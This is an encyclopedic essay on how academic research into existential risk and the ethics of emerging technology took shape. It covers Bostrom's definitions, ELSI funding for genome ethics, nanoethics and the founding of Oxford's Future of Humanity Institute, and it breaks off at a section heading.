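# Academic research on existential risk and the ethics of emerging technology: how the field formed and what it has contributed

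## What do these programmes study, and what came before them?

The ethics of emerging technology and existential risk studies are neighbouring areas of university research. Ethicists of emerging technology examine technologies that are still in research or early use, before anyone knows their final forms and effects. Universities have run programmes on the subject since about 1990. Existential risk studies, a name its own members chose, examines how humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its future. Universities have set up centres for this work since 2005, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

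A typical question for the ethicists is whether brain implants should go only to patients who need them or to anyone who can pay for a better memory. A typical question for the risk researchers is how likely a human-made pandemic is to end civilisation. Both groups ask what to do about AI more capable than people, though the ethicists tend to start from fairness and responsibility and the risk researchers from the chance that people lose control of it. The astronomer Martin Rees raises both sets of concerns within a few lines of his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an essay collection that helped to define the risk field. He mentions implants that might alter human character and then a superintelligent machine, meaning one that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

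### Two definitions and four cases

Six years before that book, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the best-known definition of an existential risk, as one whose worst outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom arrived at this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is how many people are at risk, whether one person, a local group or everyone. Intensity is how badly they would suffer. People can recover from endurable harms or cope with them, while terminal harms kill people or irreversibly cripple their prospects. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

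A third dimension is probability, by which Bostrom meant the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. Some physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody could be sure beforehand, so Bostrom counts the bomb's first test as the first existential risk made by humans.

Global catastrophic risk is a broader and less precise category than existential risk. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković applied the term to anything that might "inflict serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They excluded an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, but included an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion, even if some region escapes. They acknowledged that the category has no sharp boundary and did not set one between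 those figures. Others have set a far higher threshold. The Global Challenges Foundation, for example, uses 10% of the world's population, as Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*. In Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 scheme, existential risks are the most severe subset of global catastrophic risks.

An asteroid impact that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe under any of the definitions. Bostrom thought the asteroid would probably have to be three to ten kilometres across. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, would exceed the 2008 figures for a global catastrophe many times over, but would only just reach the Foundation's threshold. It would not be existential unless it caused a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. This classification can sound callous, but Bostrom specified that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

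A permanent world dictatorship is an existential risk even if it kills nobody. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years as an endurable risk, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. He classed a repressive world government that nobody can ever overthrow as an existential one. The two differ only in how long they last, so people living under such a regime in its tenth year could not know which kind it was. Current usage is a little looser. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a "long-lasting" global dictatorship as a standard example, and some rival definitions differ more substantially.

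A regional famine is normally neither kind of risk. But Bostrom and Ćirković list the famine of China's Great Leap Forward and the famines of British India among past global catastrophes, so in practice a regional famine can count as one if it kills enough people.

### How extinction became thinkable

Stories about the end of the world are as old as writing, but in nearly all of them somebody survives, on Earth or in an afterlife, or the world begins again. Extinction in the modern sense means that the species dies out from natural or man-made causes and never returns, while the universe carries on without it. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, quoted on the Hear This Idea podcast page *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, contrasts the two: "Where apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction anticipates the ending of sense." In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate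 Its Possible Extinction* (2020), he argues that nobody could form the modern idea of extinction until a few centuries ago.

According to Moynihan, the obstacle was a belief that nothing of value can be lost for ever. Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but he also held that every loss is made good in time. When astronomers later showed that the Earth is one planet among many, educated Europeans assumed that beings like themselves lived on the others. They could therefore believe that even if the Earth were destroyed, plenty of minds would remain elsewhere.

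Fossils did much to break down the belief. Medieval scholars had explained them as "jokes of nature", stones that happened to resemble animals. Once naturalists accepted that fossils were the remains of living things, they had to explain what had happened to the unfamiliar creatures. John Ray suggested that they were still alive in unexplored parts of the world. But the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that huge bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons, which no longer existed anywhere. By 1800 he had identified 23 extinct species.

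If species can die out and humans are a species, it seems to follow that humans can die out, but many people resisted the second premise. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field by two people who have worked in it, credits Charles Darwin with removing the supposed gap between humans and the rest of nature. Moynihan finds Darwin's effect more mixed. Many early readers took evolution to mean steady improvement, which made them more confident about human survival, and they came to fear degeneration more than extinction. The eugenics movement depended on that fear, so a complaint in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, is strongest here. The review observes that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of Moynihan's book *X-Risk*.

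Scientists' views of what could kill everyone also changed. In the 1850s, physicists concluded from the second law of thermodynamics that the sun would burn out and the Earth would freeze, though by the estimates of the time this would take tens of millions of years. Nearer dangers seemed unlikely because, from the 1830s, geologists had largely stopped using worldwide disasters to explain the past. That consensus lasted until 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Two years later, Jack Sepkoski and David Raup presented fossil evidence of five mass extinctions in 500 million years (Mani et al., 2023). The discovery of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico around 1990 persuaded most of those who still doubted the asteroid hypothesis.

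In *We're all gonna die!* (Salon, 2023), Torres gives a later date than Moynihan for when people began to think human extinction was possible. Moynihan begins with Enlightenment science, and can point to Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in the 1770s that if the Earth were destroyed, humanity would vanish with it for good. Torres begins in the nineteenth century, when Christianity lost its hold on educated people, and argues that until then almost everyone in the West would have thought extinction impossible. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Moynihan collects the earliest people to consider extinction possible, while Torres asks when the idea became widely believable. They agree that nuclear weapons made extinction a practical worry.

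### Warnings before there was a field

Novelists imagined such catastrophes early. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague empties the world. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 about machines that might replace people, and H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in 1914, three decades before they existed. Scientists began warning the public after the Second World War. Veterans of the Manhattan Project in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, publishing the first issue four months after Hiroshima. Two years later they put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. According to Beard and Bronson's *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023), the editor moved the hands to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test. They were moved as far back as seventeen minutes in 1991, and have stood at 85 seconds since January 2026 (Bulletin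 of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

At first people feared that atomic war would wreck civilisation, but few thought it could cause human extinction. Torres traces the change in opinion to Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected and scattered radioactive particles as far as India and Europe. That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk, "Man's Peril", which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* ranks as his most celebrated broadcast. The talk led to the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists stated that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race".

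The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Beard and Bronson credit the meetings with laying essential groundwork for the 1963 test ban, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Rachel Bronson ran the *Bulletin* when she wrote this, so she is hardly a neutral judge of scientists' campaigns, but the Nobel committee also gave Pugwash the 1995 Peace Prize.

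Environmental warnings developed separately. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*. *The Limits to Growth* modelled population, industry, pollution, food and resource depletion together, and concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if the trends continued. It said little about extinction. Research on nuclear winter later connected environmental and nuclear concerns. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled the effects of soot from burning cities entering the stratosphere. They concluded that the soot would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail around the world. Sagan took the finding to the press before the scientific paper appeared, and wrote that there was a real possibility of human extinction. The Alvarez hypothesis, in which dust from an asteroid impact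 blocks sunlight in the same way, had helped to prompt the research.

By the end of the twentieth century, the warnings covered a wider range of dangers. The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) discussed both the science and the ethics of extinction, and much of it concerned a disputed argument that probability theory alone makes an early end more likely than it seems. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in *Wired* that some emerging technologies were so dangerous that people should give them up, if necessary by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Rees's *Our Final Century* came out in 2003, a year after Bostrom's paper, but its approach is closer to that of these earlier works. It is a distinguished scientist's survey of engineered germs, AI, nanotechnology and physics experiments, and it gives civilisation roughly even odds of surviving the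 twenty-first century.

These writers did not share a concept. Russell spoke of universal death, the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan coined "omnicide" for the murder of everyone, and the Club of Rome meant something different. They also had no way to compare one danger with another. Beard and Torres describe the scientists' usual method as following a single causal chain, for instance from nuclear war to firestorms to soot to famine. This method can show that a danger is real, but a government can't use it to decide whether to spend its next million on asteroids or on viruses. The Doomsday Clock does combine different dangers into one reading, but that reading depends on the judgement of the people who set it.

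Bostrom and Ćirković later described the problems with failing to compare dangers. People who consider dangers one at a time may devote scarce attention and money to whichever has caught the public imagination, or adopt a precaution against one that makes another worse. They may also miss what dangers have in common. A large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all darken the sky, so preparations to feed people without sunlight would help in each case. According to Beard and Torres, however, many of the concerned scientists opposed measures of that sort, such as famine relief and civil defence. They doubted that these measures would work and worried that they would weaken the pressure to remove the danger at its source. This position was defensible for campaigners, but it left out half of risk management.

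Before these programmes, institutions such as the *Bulletin*, Pugwash and, from 1969, the Union of Concerned Scientists worked to inform the public and influence governments. But a young researcher who wanted to study all the dangers together had no university centre to join, and Leslie and Rees wrote their books while holding posts in philosophy and astronomy. In 2002 Bostrom remarked on how little systematic work there was. He blamed the newness of the technologies, the speculative and interdisciplinary nature of the subject, and a dislike of thinking about it.

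His paper supplied the missing concept and began comparing the risks. It ranked sudden extinction scenarios, from the misuse of nanotechnology to runaway global warming, roughly by how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion. Beard and Torres find that the first researchers to adopt the term otherwise kept the older scientists' method of tracing each danger from its cause.

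## How did the ethics of new technology become a university field?

By 2002, when Bostrom remarked that there was little systematic work on existential risk, ethicists who studied genetics had been receiving US government grants for more than a decade. The money came from the Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In October 1988 he told a reporter who had asked him a question that part of the budget would pay for research into the project's effects on society, a decision he announced on his own authority.

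### Ethicists on the genome budget

This research became known as ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. The planners had good reasons to want it. Eugenics had led American states to sterilise people and had inspired the Holocaust, so a project to read human genes was bound to cause alarm. Doctors would also be able to detect many diseases years before they could treat them, and NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, thought the worst harms were most likely in that interval. Someone who tested positive for a disease gene might lose a job or health insurance without any medical benefit.

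The programme began with 3% of the genome institute's budget and reached 5% in 1991, and Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, had planned no such fund until Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. The department then set aside 3%. The NIH's funding for the programme grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). Most of that increase came from growth in the institute's research budget, since the programme's share less than doubled.

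The first grants covered subjects including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, genetic counselling, the history of eugenics and the ownership of genes. By September 1991 the programme had funded 25 research grants and ten national conferences. In 2023, 60% of the money went to research that academics had proposed, 22% to activities the institute had planned, 11% to training and 3% to ethics research inside larger genome studies. The institute's planned activities were chiefly centres of excellence at universities, a national resource centre and a congress every two years.

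This spending gave young researchers a career path. They could train on an ELSI fellowship, win a small grant and then a larger one, and join a centre. Dolan and colleagues, who work at a centre that the programme funds, write that before the programme there was "virtually no" literature to help people think about the social effects of a new technology. That understates the work done in bioethics, which had its own journals by the 1980s. But few universities employed people to study a technology's consequences while scientists were still developing it.

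Other governments copied the arrangement. The European Union introduced "ELSA" in 1994, with "aspects" in place of "implications". Canada's genome agency has run a similar programme since 2000, and in 2004 the Dutch genomics initiative gave 5% of its budget to the work. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014) point out in *Adapt or perish?* that in each case funders chose the name and researchers then fitted their work to it. They add that European researchers welcomed "ELSA" partly because ELSI had a reputation for being too friendly to genomics.

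### Nanoethics and its neighbours

Nanotechnology, the control of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, was the next large beneficiary. In 2003 Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer of the University of Toronto (the Canadian bioethicist, not the Australian philosopher) published "Mind the gap". According to Ferrari's *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics* (2010), they searched databases for articles on nanotechnology published between 1985 and September 2002, then screened the results for the keywords "ethics" and "social implications". They found little and argued that ethics was lagging behind the science and that the gap had to close at once for nanotechnology to avoid a moratorium.

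The count was weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. A keyword search misses work that treats the same problems under other names, such as privacy or toxicology, and a small literature does not prove that anyone needs a larger one. But the paper was influential. Six years later, in *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) cited a journal called *NanoEthics*, which began in 2007, at least ten books, and more than 100 papers and reports, though they thought far too much of this work was speculation. Early contributors spent much effort justifying the field's existence. Ferrari reports one argument that nanoethics must have a subject because so much money had gone to it, which the philosopher Armin Grunwald collected in order to reject.

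The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (December 2003) put the national nanotechnology programme into law. One provision, now in the U.S. Code (2011), called for an "American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center" to study the technology's societal, ethical and environmental implications and recommend how to deal with problems in advance. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, argue that the act contained an unresolved conflict, because Congress wanted rapid development but also wanted scientists to take society's concerns into account.

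The National Science Foundation responded by funding a network of university groups. Arizona State University received $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million, out of five-year grants totalling $14.3 million, according to Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology*. The national initiative was spending about $1 billion a year, so the grants made up roughly 0.3% of its budget, compared with ELSI's 5% share. The initiative paid for some other work on societal questions, but ethicists of nanotechnology never had a fixed share guaranteed by law. Each centre later won a second grant of more than $6 million, according to *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society* and *UCSB To Receive $6 Million Renewal Grant*. That money ran out in the mid-2010s. By then Arizona State had opened a permanent School for the Future of Innovation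 in Society, headed by David Guston, the political scientist who directed its nanotechnology centre.

Neuroethics, the ethics of brain science and of devices that alter the brain, relied more on private money at first. The Dana Foundation, a charity that supports brain research, sponsored a 2002 conference in San Francisco that gave the field its name and agenda. A professional society followed in 2006 and specialist journals soon after. Large public funds came later, through the American and European brain research programmes that began in 2013. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked on a related subject, human enhancement.

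Ethicists took up synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms, before there was much to study. In 1999 a group led by Mildred Cho examined the ethics of building a minimal genome. In 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter announced a bacterial cell with a laboratory-made genome, and President Obama asked his bioethics commission for advice. The commission recommended "prudent vigilance" rather than a moratorium. *From reading to writing genomes* calls the original ELSI programme a template for funders in the United States and abroad, and argues that ELSI researchers should now turn to synthetic genomes.

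### The Collingridge dilemma and three responses

All these programmes paid ethicists to start early, which has a drawback that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, factories, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A town planner in 1905 could easily have kept cars out of a city centre but had no reason to. By 1965 the reasons were clear, but the city depended on cars.

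Collingridge advised people to choose technologies they could correct later and to keep their options open. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, but much of the field's work has gone into improving foresight. Its methods differ mainly in how far they rely on foresight.

Technology assessment is the oldest of them. From 1972 to 1995 the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff wrote expert reports on the likely effects of new technologies. Critics found this approach too technical and too dependent on scientists and engineers. In 2002 Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed "real-time" assessment, in which social scientists work alongside the researchers while the technology is taking shape. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for Award #0531194* (2010) describes how the Arizona State centre did this. Staff developed scenarios of possible futures, discussed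 them with members of the public, and brought social scientists together with natural scientists. In 2008 the centre organised a forum in which about 75 ordinary citizens at six sites deliberated on human enhancement. The scenarios were meant to make people readier to respond to whatever happened, so they did not have to be accurate.

Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, relies more heavily on forecasts. His *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012) observes that it is safer to consider only the problems any version of a technology will have, such as the radioactive waste from nuclear power, but that this misses problems that depend on particular products and uses. His method therefore has three levels. The technology is a family of techniques, an artefact is a device or procedure built with them, and an application is a particular use of an artefact. Ethicists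 first forecast what will exist at each level. They ask engineers about the technology, but for artefacts and applications they also need existing forecasts and panels of experts, including historians, sociologists and marketing people. Next they identify ethical problems by comparing the forecasts with a checklist of harms, rights, justice and well-being. Then they judge how serious and how likely each problem is and which values conflict. They can also go on to advise designers or governments, or decide who is responsible for what.

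With brain implants, for example, the technology level covers techniques for recording from nerve cells or stimulating them with electrodes. Whatever device is built, putting it inside the skull requires surgery, and using it to stimulate the brain may change how a person feels or thinks.

At the artefact level, ethicists might compare a stimulator that delivers fixed pulses with one that records brain activity and adjusts itself. The second stores data about its user, which raises privacy issues. Brey insists on translating such values into conditions that someone can check, and he treats information privacy as control over who can access facts about oneself. Ethicists would then ask whether patients can see the recordings and stop the manufacturer from sharing them.

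Different applications raise different problems. A stimulator for Parkinson's disease may alter a patient's mood or even personality, an effect that Nordmann and Rip thought nanoethicists were neglecting. When a doctor uses a similar device to treat depression, changing the patient's mood is the purpose. An ethicist concerned with autonomy could ask whether the patient can turn the device off, and whether the patient approved of the change beforehand and still does afterwards. If a healthy person buys an implant to improve memory, the relevant item on the checklist is fairness, because colleagues who can't afford one may fall behind.

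At the evaluation stage, these problems no longer look equally urgent. The mood changes affect patients who have implants now, and they involve a conflict, since a patient may feel much better but seem like a different person to their family. Memory implants for healthy people depend on several advances that may not happen. An ethicist following Brey would probably advise designers to include an accessible off switch and clinics to ask families about personality changes, and would keep the fairness problem under review.

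The method is orderly, but its results depend on the forecasts, and Brey concedes that forecasters will miss many applications and predict some that never appear. Checklists have gaps. Around 2020 the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 people with devices that nobody would repair. Brey's list includes "harm to health", but an ethicist would have had to consider bankruptcy to foresee this problem. Because checklists can miss problems, Brey recommends surveying the literature and the views of those affected. He describes parts of his approach as still sketchy.

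A third response, responsible research and innovation, places less weight on any single forecast. Its best-known version, which Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013, has four dimensions. Anticipation means asking what might happen, including unintended effects. Reflexivity means that researchers and funders examine their own assumptions and motives. Inclusion means involving the public and others with a stake in the result. Responsiveness, the dimension closest to Collingridge's own advice, means being able and willing to change direction after learning something.

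The European Union made responsible research and innovation a theme of its €80 billion research programme for 2014–2020, but its version consisted of public engagement, open access, gender, ethics and science education. Researchers could satisfy most of these requirements without reconsidering their projects. In 2014, Zwart and colleagues found little new in the talk of anticipation and inclusion, which ELSA researchers already practised, and thought the real novelty was an emphasis on jobs and competitiveness. The next European programme, which began in 2021, dropped the dedicated funding stream.

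### Do researchers change course?

These methods are of limited use if scientists don't change their work in response. In the mid-2000s Erik Fisher, then a doctoral student, spent almost three years in Roop Mahajan's engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, talking to researchers about their decisions as they made them. A later project of his, Socio-Technical Integration Research, placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories on three continents. For each decision, the student asked what opportunity the scientist saw, what considerations mattered, what the alternatives were and what might result.

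Fisher and his colleagues reported that the conversations led scientists to change materials, experimental designs and safety practices. These results are encouraging, but the people who recorded the changes were also trying to bring them about. Most changes concerned how to do an experiment rather than whether to do it.

A larger attempt, at the synthetic biology centre Synberc, went badly. The National Science Foundation founded the centre in 2006 and included social research from the start, led by the Berkeley anthropologist Paul Rabinow. He wanted biologists and anthropologists to set the centre's aims together, but he had no power over the scientists' funding or promotion. By 2011 he had lost the post. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), he and Gaymon Bennett described their colleagues as mostly indifferent to what they had to offer, though the scientists presumably saw the anthropologists'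 contribution differently.

The clearest case of a changed decision involved a research funder. A British project called SPICE planned to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high, as a step towards finding out whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the Earth. The research council funding it made the test conditional on a review based on responsible innovation. In 2011 the reviewers asked for more work on public engagement and on the consequences, and the council postponed the test. The project's leader cancelled it the following year, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that created a conflict of interest. The review therefore delayed the experiment, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to the cancellation. Macnaghten chaired the panel and Owen helped to design the process, and both later used the case to support their framework.

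### The charge of providing cover

Some critics think ELSI was never meant to change anything. Their best evidence comes from Watson, who said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked" (*Science*, quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*). Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the ELSI working group, reported that he also said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews was not a neutral witness, as she had resigned in 1996, accusing Watson's successor, Francis Collins, of interfering in the group's budget and positions. But the rest of the group also resigned after an official review proposed restructuring it, and its successors concentrated on reviewing grants and suggesting priorities. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but said that it was not a free-standing commission and that its autonomy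 had to have limits.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a version of the complaint that does not depend on anyone's motives. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, he argued that ELSI researchers paid too much attention to the social consequences of genetics and too little to steering the research itself, and that they could not be truly independent of a project that employed them.

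Defenders point out that ELSI research informed a government advisory report that became part of the evidence in the 2013 Supreme Court case that ended patents on naturally occurring genes. They also say it contributed to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic tests, and to the NIH's rules for sharing genomic data. Dolan and colleagues argue that grant-funded research also has an advantage over a commission, because any American scholar can apply and the work continues for as long as the science does. They do not think the programme should have to prove a direct effect on policy.

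These claims come mainly from the funder and its grantees, though NHGRI makes the most important one modestly, saying that ELSI scholarship "contributed momentum" to the 2008 act. Even if they are somewhat exaggerated, they show that the programme produced more than talk. They don't answer Kitcher's objection, because nearly all of them concern what people may do with genetic information once they have it, and none involved a change to the course of the sequencing. Perhaps little about the sequencing needed to change, but an ethicist who thought otherwise had no way to act on that view.

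### Who pays in 2026

ELSI is still running, but under more strain than before. A review of its history covers more than 600 projects in 35 years, according to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026). The institute has lost its communications staff and can't update its website. Its advisers want it to tell researchers that ELSI work is valued and still funded, and to help trainees find jobs that don't depend on federal money. NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026), which staff put forward on the same day in May, proposes continuing the main grants with only minor changes.

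The Dutch government has funded a broader programme, Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, which began in 2020 with €17.9 million for ten years. The programme is a consortium of Dutch universities, and Brey led the bid. Its members study technologies that unsettle basic concepts as well as laws and markets. They often use the example of the mechanical ventilator, because doctors had to reconsider what death was once machines could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working. The grant is not part of any technology's development budget, so it avoids the problem that Kitcher saw in ELSI.

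Universities have financed AI ethics institutes in more varied ways. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with £10 million from a charitable trust. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI grew out of a £150 million gift to the humanities in 2019 from Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment company Blackstone. The same year, the Technical University of Munich took $7.5 million from Facebook to start an institute. Facebook and the university both promised that the researchers would be independent, as the genome project's ethicists had also been promised. But Facebook's funding was for five years, and no law required the company to renew it.

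## How did existential risk become a university field, and why did two Oxford centres close?

A private donor also paid for the first university centre on existential risk. James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, believed that civilisation would either flourish or collapse in the twenty-first century. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it, enough to pay a few people for three years, went to Nick Bostrom, who used it to found the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

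The journalist Tom Ough describes how this came about in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, written for *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from FHI's largest funder. Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and Bostrom took his case to the university's fundraisers. According to FHI legend, he also happened to sit next to Martin at a dinner for donors. The other detailed account is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), by Anders Sandberg. He joined in January 2006 as one of the first three researchers, and he warns that his version is neither unbiased nor complete.

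### Transhumanists and the first wave

In the 1990s Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks came out of that community and appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. One of the paper's four categories of catastrophe, the "crunch", covers outcomes in which human life goes on but people can never develop into "posthumanity", such as a comfortable world where technology has permanently stopped advancing.

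Beard and Torres, in their history of the field, treat this as the first of three waves of research. People in the first wave valued the transhuman future that technology might bring and feared that the same technologies would destroy humanity first. The scheme is useful, but Beard and Torres are participants in the field they describe. Beard works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Torres once shared much of the outlook of FHI's researchers and then became one of their fiercest critics. Both are closer to the third wave, which draws on disaster studies and environmental science, than to the transhumanists.

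FHI's formal purpose was broader than avoiding disaster. On its first website, in October 2005, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Martin's gift had created a school of research institutes at Oxford, most of which studied particular topics. FHI's job was to look out for long-term problems that cut across them.

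### Enhancement and extinction in one office

The new institute shared offices in Littlegate House with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which a Japanese foundation had supported since 2003. Sandberg recalls that FHI grew up "inside and alongside" the centre.

The European Union funded FHI's first large project, ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 and studied the ethics and social effects of human enhancement. FHI and the Uehiro Centre did the Oxford share of the work, on cognitive enhancement, or ways to improve memory, attention or reasoning in people who are not ill. This was ethics of emerging technology in the ordinary sense, with a list of reports to deliver. Sandberg admits that the researchers delivered them partly to gain room for questions they cared about more, and Oxford's research on existential risk developed partly in this way.

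By the institute's count, four people, including Bostrom, produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. Grants required some of this work, and one member of staff complained at the time that a shortage of unrestricted money forced them to "chase academic funding pots". Outside academics on the appointment panels also wanted candidates whose research they could recognise. Sandberg was not an obvious philosophy hire. At his interview, he explained some neuroscience to the faculty and told the panel he could build websites.

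Over these years the institute settled on three interests: human enhancement and other technologies that might change the human condition, global catastrophic and existential risk, and how to reason well about such uncertain matters. Some projects belonged to more than one. In 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure in enough detail to run it as software, and in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a plan of the steps required. Emulation was relevant to both enhancement and risk because it might create a new kind of person and might also lead to machines that outthink people.

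In July 2008, FHI brought risk researchers together at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The essay collection that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković came out the same year. Until then, specialists in asteroids, nuclear war or nanotechnology had mostly met colleagues in their own fields. AI was one of several topics at the conference, and the speakers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist from California who was already warning about machines more intelligent than people. Sandberg, who may be partial as one of the hosts, calls the conference an important milestone in building an academic community. The book and the conference did give people who wanted to compare dangers a text to cite and put them in touch with each other.

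By 2010 FHI was winding down its work on enhancement, although academic and public interest in the subject was still strong. Bostrom's group chose topics by asking where its effort would make the most difference to the future, and it had concluded that enhancement would matter much less in the coming years than AI and global catastrophes. The Uehiro ethicists kept working on the brain, and the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) mentions a colleague who advises a European project on miniature brain implants that respond to the activity they record. The two groups shared a building until 2021, but by then they had few subjects in common.

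### From a chapter on AI to an institute about it

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, which he published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*. While he wrote, an FHI study group discussed the drafts and turned some of the discussions into papers. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety.

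In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and gave attendees an early manuscript of the book. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke there. A second conference followed in December 2012, alongside the annual meeting of researchers who hoped to build machines with general intelligence. At a third, in 2013, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main address. Many AI practitioners doubted there was any science in the subject. FHI's researchers responded by submitting papers to AI conferences, where those practitioners would review them.

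Some of the work in these years fell outside the plan. A related programme at Oxford, which began in 2011 with more of Martin's money, produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. It became one of the most quoted figures in the debate on AI and work, though Sandberg thinks people widely misunderstood it. The reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study the risk created by insurers relying on the same few computer models of natural catastrophes, since a mistake in one model could hurt many companies at once. In 2015 the researchers produced a system for scoring this risk, then passed the subject on to another Oxford group because it had never suited FHI well.

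### Effective altruists and the second wave

Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, was one of FHI's senior researchers and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. He had promised to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, and he co-founded a charity whose members pledge to give away a tenth of their income. The movement first focused on poverty in poor countries. During the 2010s, many of its leading members adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and reducing existential risk became one of their main causes.

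Beard and Torres date the second wave of the field from this change. People could now join without wanting a posthuman future, as long as they believed that future people matter as much as present ones and that there could be very many of them. This opened the subject to moral philosophers and economists who would never have joined the Extropians, and it attracted donors, above all the foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

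The two waves overlap, however. In 2003, Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" that extinction and delays to technological development are enormously bad because of the future lives lost. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill later cited the paper in their case for a strong form of longtermism. Ord and Bostrom also worked in the same rooms for years. The effective altruists changed who supported the research and how researchers justified it in public, but much of the underlying argument predated them.

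In 2018 Oxford gained a second centre, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), with Greaves as its founding director. Like FHI, it belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy. Its researchers were philosophers and economists, later joined by psychologists. Their central question was how someone who wants to do the most good, without favouring any group, should choose among causes. The subjects they studied included extinction, animal welfare, charitable giving and what to do when nobody can foresee an action's long-run effects.

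### Cambridge and beyond

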